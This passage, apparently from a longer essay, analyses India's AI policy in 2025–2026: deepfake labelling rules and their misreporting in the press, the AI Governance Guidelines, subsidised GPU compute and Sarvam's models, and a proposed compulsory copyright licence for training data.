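A notice that fills the screen for the first second of a ten-minute video arguably counts as "prominent", but anyone who starts watching later will miss it. On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed to close this gap by requiring the label to stay visible throughout. A continuous label is also harder to cut out than a notice at the start, though a determined forger can still crop or blur it. Shortly after the proposal, Remfry & Sagar's *The Rising Tide Of Deepfakes In India* (2026) discussed a Bombay High Court ruling that upheld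 the film actor Kartik Aaryan's rights over the use of his identity, in a case that partly concerned deepfakes.

The proposal does not seem to have become law. In August the government summarised the duties then in force as clear labels and traceable metadata, and did not mention continuous display. Later that month Hindustan Times reported that the ministry might notify a different proposed rule separately, which suggests it was handling its pending amendments one at a time.

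That August summary also caused some confusion. On 6 August Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, said that intermediaries "are now required" to take down unlawful information within three hours instead of 36, as the news agency IANS reported in *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The rules he was describing had been in force since February. He also mentioned SAHYOG, a government portal for sending removal notices, and two tools for detecting fakes.

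In *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), The New Indian Express, which readers often confuse with Barik's newspaper, wrongly reported the statement as a proposal for sweeping changes. Singh made the same mistake in The Pioneer the next day and wrongly gave the current deadline as 36 hours, even though the article mentioned the February 2026 amendment and described how the "final rules" had replaced the 10% label. Singh's article also referred to a 24-hour deadline for all unlawful content, which appears in neither the old rules nor the new ones.

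This is an easy mistake to make, because "now" can mean since this morning or since February, and the ministry has often announced existing duties as though they were new, as it did after the Mandanna video. But it matters, because a small platform that believed either story would have thought it had 33 more hours than it did, and a citizen would have thought there was still time to object.

In October 2026 the ministry returned to making requests. Before protests planned for the 10th, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). The government had also extended an order against Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth without an internet connection. The ministry said that any action platforms took had to comply with the IT Act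 and Rules. But "misleading" is a much wider category than "unlawful". An exaggerated estimate of crowd size is misleading but in most cases legal. For now a platform can decline a request to act on such a post without breaking any rule. If the ministry goes ahead with the proposal to make its advisories binding, declining could bring legal action.

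## Light regulation, public computing power and payment for training data

On 5 November 2025, two weeks after publishing draft rules for compulsory deepfake labels, MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in which it told companies that India did not need a general law on AI. The two moves are broadly consistent, because the labelling rules amend existing law to deal with one specific harm, which is roughly what the committee behind the guidelines recommended.

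Rahul Matthan, a lawyer on the committee, pointed out in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025) that the guidelines are only recommendations, and that the government would decide which to carry out.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and what they recommended

The government set up an advisory group on AI in 2023 under its principal scientific adviser. A sub-committee of that group wrote a draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July the ministry appointed a new committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review the submissions and write the final version. Ravindran and two other members had sat on the sub-committee, so they were reviewing comments on their own draft.

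At least four of the eleven people listed worked for or advised the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to fund AI. Another, Amlan Mohanty, co-wrote the Carnegie India study that had found the government divided over how strictly to regulate. None of the eleven came from a consumer or digital rights group. A committee like this was likely to favour promoting AI, though that doesn't make its conclusions wrong.

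Accounts differ on how much the guidelines changed from the January draft. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report carried by LexisNexis, called the final version "a significantly changed revision". *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, stressed continuity, with the draft supplying the concepts and the final version adding institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools. The seven principles, at least, are new in their present form. The committee adapted them from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee published in August 2025, seven months after the draft.

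The seven principles are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of them could appear in any country's AI policy. Only "innovation over restraint" sets a priority between competing aims. The committee wanted regulators to put responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. They rarely are, so the principle alone gives little guidance, but the committee made it more concrete by advising regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals" and licensing unless they are necessary. MeitY's short-lived permission requirement of March 2024 was a mandatory approval of this kind.

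The committee proposed creating an AI Governance Group, chaired by the principal scientific adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Enforcement would stay with each sector's regulator, such as the Reserve Bank for banks.

The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, but it wanted changes to existing laws. One of these is directly relevant to the argument over Gemini. The committee thought safe harbour would probably not protect many AI systems that generate or modify content, and it recommended amending the Information Technology Act to specify how the law classifies such systems and who is liable for them. That is clearer than the case-by-case answer the government gave Parliament in July 2026.

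### Is existing law enough?

The committee mainly argued that existing law already covers many of the harms from AI, including impersonation by deepfake, and that Parliament can close any gaps with narrow amendments. Its best example is the law against revealing the sex of a foetus, which aims to prevent sex-selective abortion. The committee wanted that law reviewed because an AI model that reads medical scans could be misused to reveal the sex, a problem that a general AI act might well have missed.

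The committee also argued that voluntary measures can adapt as the technology changes, and that heavy compliance duties would burden a young industry. The claim about burden is plausible for the same reason that the three-hour takedown deadline is hardest on small platforms, but the committee did not estimate what early rules would cost Indian companies. In its survey of other countries, it placed India closer to Japan and Singapore, which rely largely on voluntary guidance, than to the European Union, whose AI Act sets duties according to risk. *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025) also contrasted India's approach with those of the EU, China and the United States.

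Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, wrote in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025) that the framework "focuses largely on industry self-regulation" and doubted whether the document counted as regulation at all. The committee's own list of ways to hold companies to account gives this criticism some support. It includes transparency reports, self-certification and monitoring by competitors, and the committee acknowledged that voluntary frameworks have no legal force.

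Sinha's criticism is rather weak for banking but strong for hiring. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, the Reserve Bank can act against the bank. The committee mentioned that a company's software might reject job applicants because of errors in its data, but the sector regulators it listed cover finance, insurance, telecoms and health, and none supervises hiring. An applicant would have to discover the error and then find a law that it broke, with little help.

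To learn about such harms, the committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report their own failures without fear of penalties. This plan has a similar weakness. Aviation has used confidential reporting of this kind with some success, but a biased hiring model is easier to hide than a crash, and the companies with the most failures to report may be the least willing to report them.

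The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on data protection. The committee cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act as the law that governs the use of personal data to train AI without consent. Parliament passed the act in August 2023, but the government had not notified the rules needed to apply it, so it was still not in force when the guidelines came out. The government notified the rules later that month and gave companies eighteen months to meet most of the duties.

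Even in force, the act leaves basic questions about AI open, and the committee listed several:

- The act exempts some publicly available personal data, but it is unclear how far this covers training. A person who posts her own photograph has made it public. If a friend posts it, she has not.
- Data protection law generally lets a company use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. A general-purpose model has no single purpose that a company could name in advance.
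- The act has exceptions for research and for certain "legitimate uses", and nobody has settled whether building a commercial model fits either of them.

Barik's confirmed reporting on data protection is limited to his 2021 exclusives on an earlier bill. The Indian Express published an explainer on India's AI guidelines on 11 November 2025, but the summary by Vision IAS, a civil service exam coaching company, lists no author. According to Vision IAS's *What govt's AI guidelines mean for tech regulation in India* (2025), the explainer began with the aim of balancing innovation against accountability and safety, then covered the recommendations and the history of the draft.

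The concerns came next and were mostly about foreign companies. One was that these companies might misuse what Indian users type into chatbots. Another was "inference risk", the risk that someone could work out something sensitive from a series of harmless-looking questions. If officials in one ministry keep asking a chatbot about lithium deposits, for example, its operator may guess what the ministry is planning. These problems are real, but they differ from Sinha's complaint that India was leaving its own industry to supervise itself. The summary does not mention that complaint, though a two-minute digest could easily have left it out. The explainer also covered the draft labelling rules and the loss of immunity for breaking them, so readers would not have concluded that India's approach was entirely voluntary.

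### The government changes its mind

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws and sector regulators could handle AI, and that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage. But by July 2026, IT secretary S. Krishnan was leaning towards separate legislation. Kumar (2026) reported Krishnan's remarks in The New Indian Express article *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* and connected them with cyber threats and deepfakes.

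IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He did not explain what had changed. The committee had left room for a reversal in the guidelines by basing its conclusion on the "current assessment of risks", but its action plan listed new laws among the long-term steps, and Vaishnaw said one was needed less than a year later.

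It is not clear how different the new approach will be. When Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper two weeks earlier, he said that the industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks and that legislation alone could not govern the technology, as Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) also described a key role for industry in regulation. Much of Sinha's objection could still apply to a law that relies on industry in this way.

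The paper then missed its one-month deadline. Hindustan Times reported in December that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. That is a reasonable excuse for revising a consultation paper, but it also counts against the view that India can safely wait. If the models are changing faster than officials can draft consultation questions, voluntary commitments drafted in 2025 are probably out of date too.

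### Subsidised chips and Indian models

India pairs light regulation with public spending on AI. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (103.7 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the time). The most visible part of the Mission is subsidised access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run AI models. Private data centre companies supply the chips, and start-ups and researchers book time on them through a government portal. In 2025 Abhishek Singh, who ran the Mission and sat on the guidelines committee, put the subsidised price at ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar, according to Indian Masterminds (2025).

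MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) put the official total above 34,000 in May 2025, and it had reached 38,231 by the end of August. These totals counted chips that suppliers had promised to provide, many of which were not yet running. That summer Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* found about half of the May total in place. Two of the ten suppliers chosen in the first round, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none and said they had until 7 August to install theirs. In February 2026 the government announced plans for 20,000 more GPUs.

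The computing time that users receive is probably a better measure. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It would take 38,231 chips about ten days to supply that, running continuously. The total probably leaves out the companies building large models. One of them, Sarvam AI, was due to receive 4,000 chips for six months, or about 17.5 million GPU hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects.

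Sarvam, a start-up founded in Bengaluru in 2023, was the government's first choice to build an Indian large language model. The Indian Express reported the selection in April 2025, and Drishti IAS's *Sarvam to Build India's First Indigenous AI Model* summarised its story, again without a byline. The newspaper said the model was planned to have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and that Sarvam was not expected to release it openly. Sarvam asked for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Will Build India's First Indigenous AI Foundational model*. Singh later said that an Indian model should be ready by the end of 2025.

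| | Expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's model | Six months from April 2025 | Announced in February 2026, after about ten months |
| Size | 70 billion parameters | Two models, of 30 billion and 105 billion |
| Release | Not open | Anyone can download and use both, since March 2026 |
| Subsidised chips | 34,000 announced in May | About 17,000 installed that summer |

Sarvam was late but delivered more than the newspaper had led readers to expect, though comparing the models by size slightly overstates its achievement. The larger model uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only about a tenth of the parameters are active for each word or part of a word it produces. This makes it cheaper to run, but it isn't necessarily more capable than an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters.

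Vision IAS's *India unveiled three Sovereign AI models at the AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that two other groups presented models at the same summit in New Delhi. BharatGen's Param2 is a multilingual model with 17 billion parameters, and Gnani.ai's Vachana turns text into speech. By August the government had selected 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models that handle more than text and 8 for small language models.

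Officials justify this spending by arguing that foreign companies have too little reason to serve speakers of India's smaller languages or to build for its public services. They also argue that a country that depends on foreign models can lose access to them. A briefing from PIB, the government's press office, made both arguments and put support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, about 2.4% of the Mission's budget.

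The language argument for Indian models is stronger than the independence argument, because independence is harder to achieve. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* notes that GPUs come mainly from one country. An Indian model trained on imported chips protects India if a foreign company withdraws its chatbot, but not if a foreign government restricts the supply of chips.

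In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets companies use its models alongside Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Critics asked why a company that the state had funded to reduce dependence on foreign AI was now selling it. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the service ran on privately financed chips and that Sarvam's subsidised allotment had ended in March. Krishnan saw no contradiction and no misuse of public support, though the ministry was relying on information from Sarvam. Kumar's reply is adequate on the use of the chips if his facts are right, but it leaves open the larger question of whether enough customers want the Indian models. The government will need to know that before it pays for more of them.

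The subsidies also give the government a stake in the companies it may have to regulate. The guidelines committee described support for the first model builders as 40% grants and 60% equity. A ministry that owns part of a company, or has tied its reputation to one, has some reason to regulate it leniently.

### Who pays for the training data?

Models also need text, pictures and sound to learn from, and much of this material is copyrighted. Indian copyright law allows "fair dealing" for private use and research, but the guidelines committee noted that this exception covers only non-commercial use and excludes research by institutions. A company that trains a commercial model on newspaper articles may therefore be infringing copyright.

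The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which handles copyright, appointed a committee on the question in April 2025 and published the first part of its answer that December. *One nation one license one payment* (2025) proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had obtained lawfully, without asking the owner, who could not refuse. Once the product was earning money, the developer would pay royalties to a central body, provisionally called the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, which would share them out among creators, as Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* explained.

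The committee rejected both sides' preferred options, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Large technology companies favoured a free exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Creators favoured voluntary licences, which would let them set a price or refuse. Views within the government also differed somewhat. Weeks earlier, MeitY's guidelines committee had suggested an approach that "enables Text and Data Mining" while protecting copyright holders. But Bansal (2025), in *MeitY Backs Mandatory AI Copyright Licensing*, reported that the ministry itself had supported a statutory licence.

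No start-up can negotiate with a million authors, and most authors would never receive an offer, so a compulsory licence with a common fund may be the only way that a little-known Tamil poet gets paid. A national newspaper, however, has an archive that AI companies want and lawyers who can bargain over it, and the licence would take away its power to refuse. Storyboard18's *India's AI copyright gamble* reported warnings of forced participation, market distortion and risks to publishers. Sharing out the money would also be difficult, because there is no reliable way to measure how much any one article contributed to a model's answers.

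The proposal does not seem to have become law, which would require amending the Copyright Act. Its value could change with the outcome of a suit that the Delhi High Court took up in November 2024. The news agency ANI accuses OpenAI of infringing its copyright by storing its material and using it to train ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that owners can opt out of such use, and Anand and Rampal leave open whether that makes the use fair. AI companies will have a strong reason to accept a compulsory licence if ANI wins, but they will object to paying for something already legal if OpenAI does.

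The Indian Express has an interest in the outcome. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the newspaper was among the publishers seeking to join ANI's case, along with its trade body, the Digital News Publishers Association. Its interest in the licence is mixed, because the licence would bring it royalties but take away its right to refuse. Still, the newspaper should tell readers of its copyright coverage about the lawsuit, and a sentence in each article would be enough. No story on the licence or the lawsuit carries Barik's confirmed byline, so it isn't possible to say whether he discloses it.
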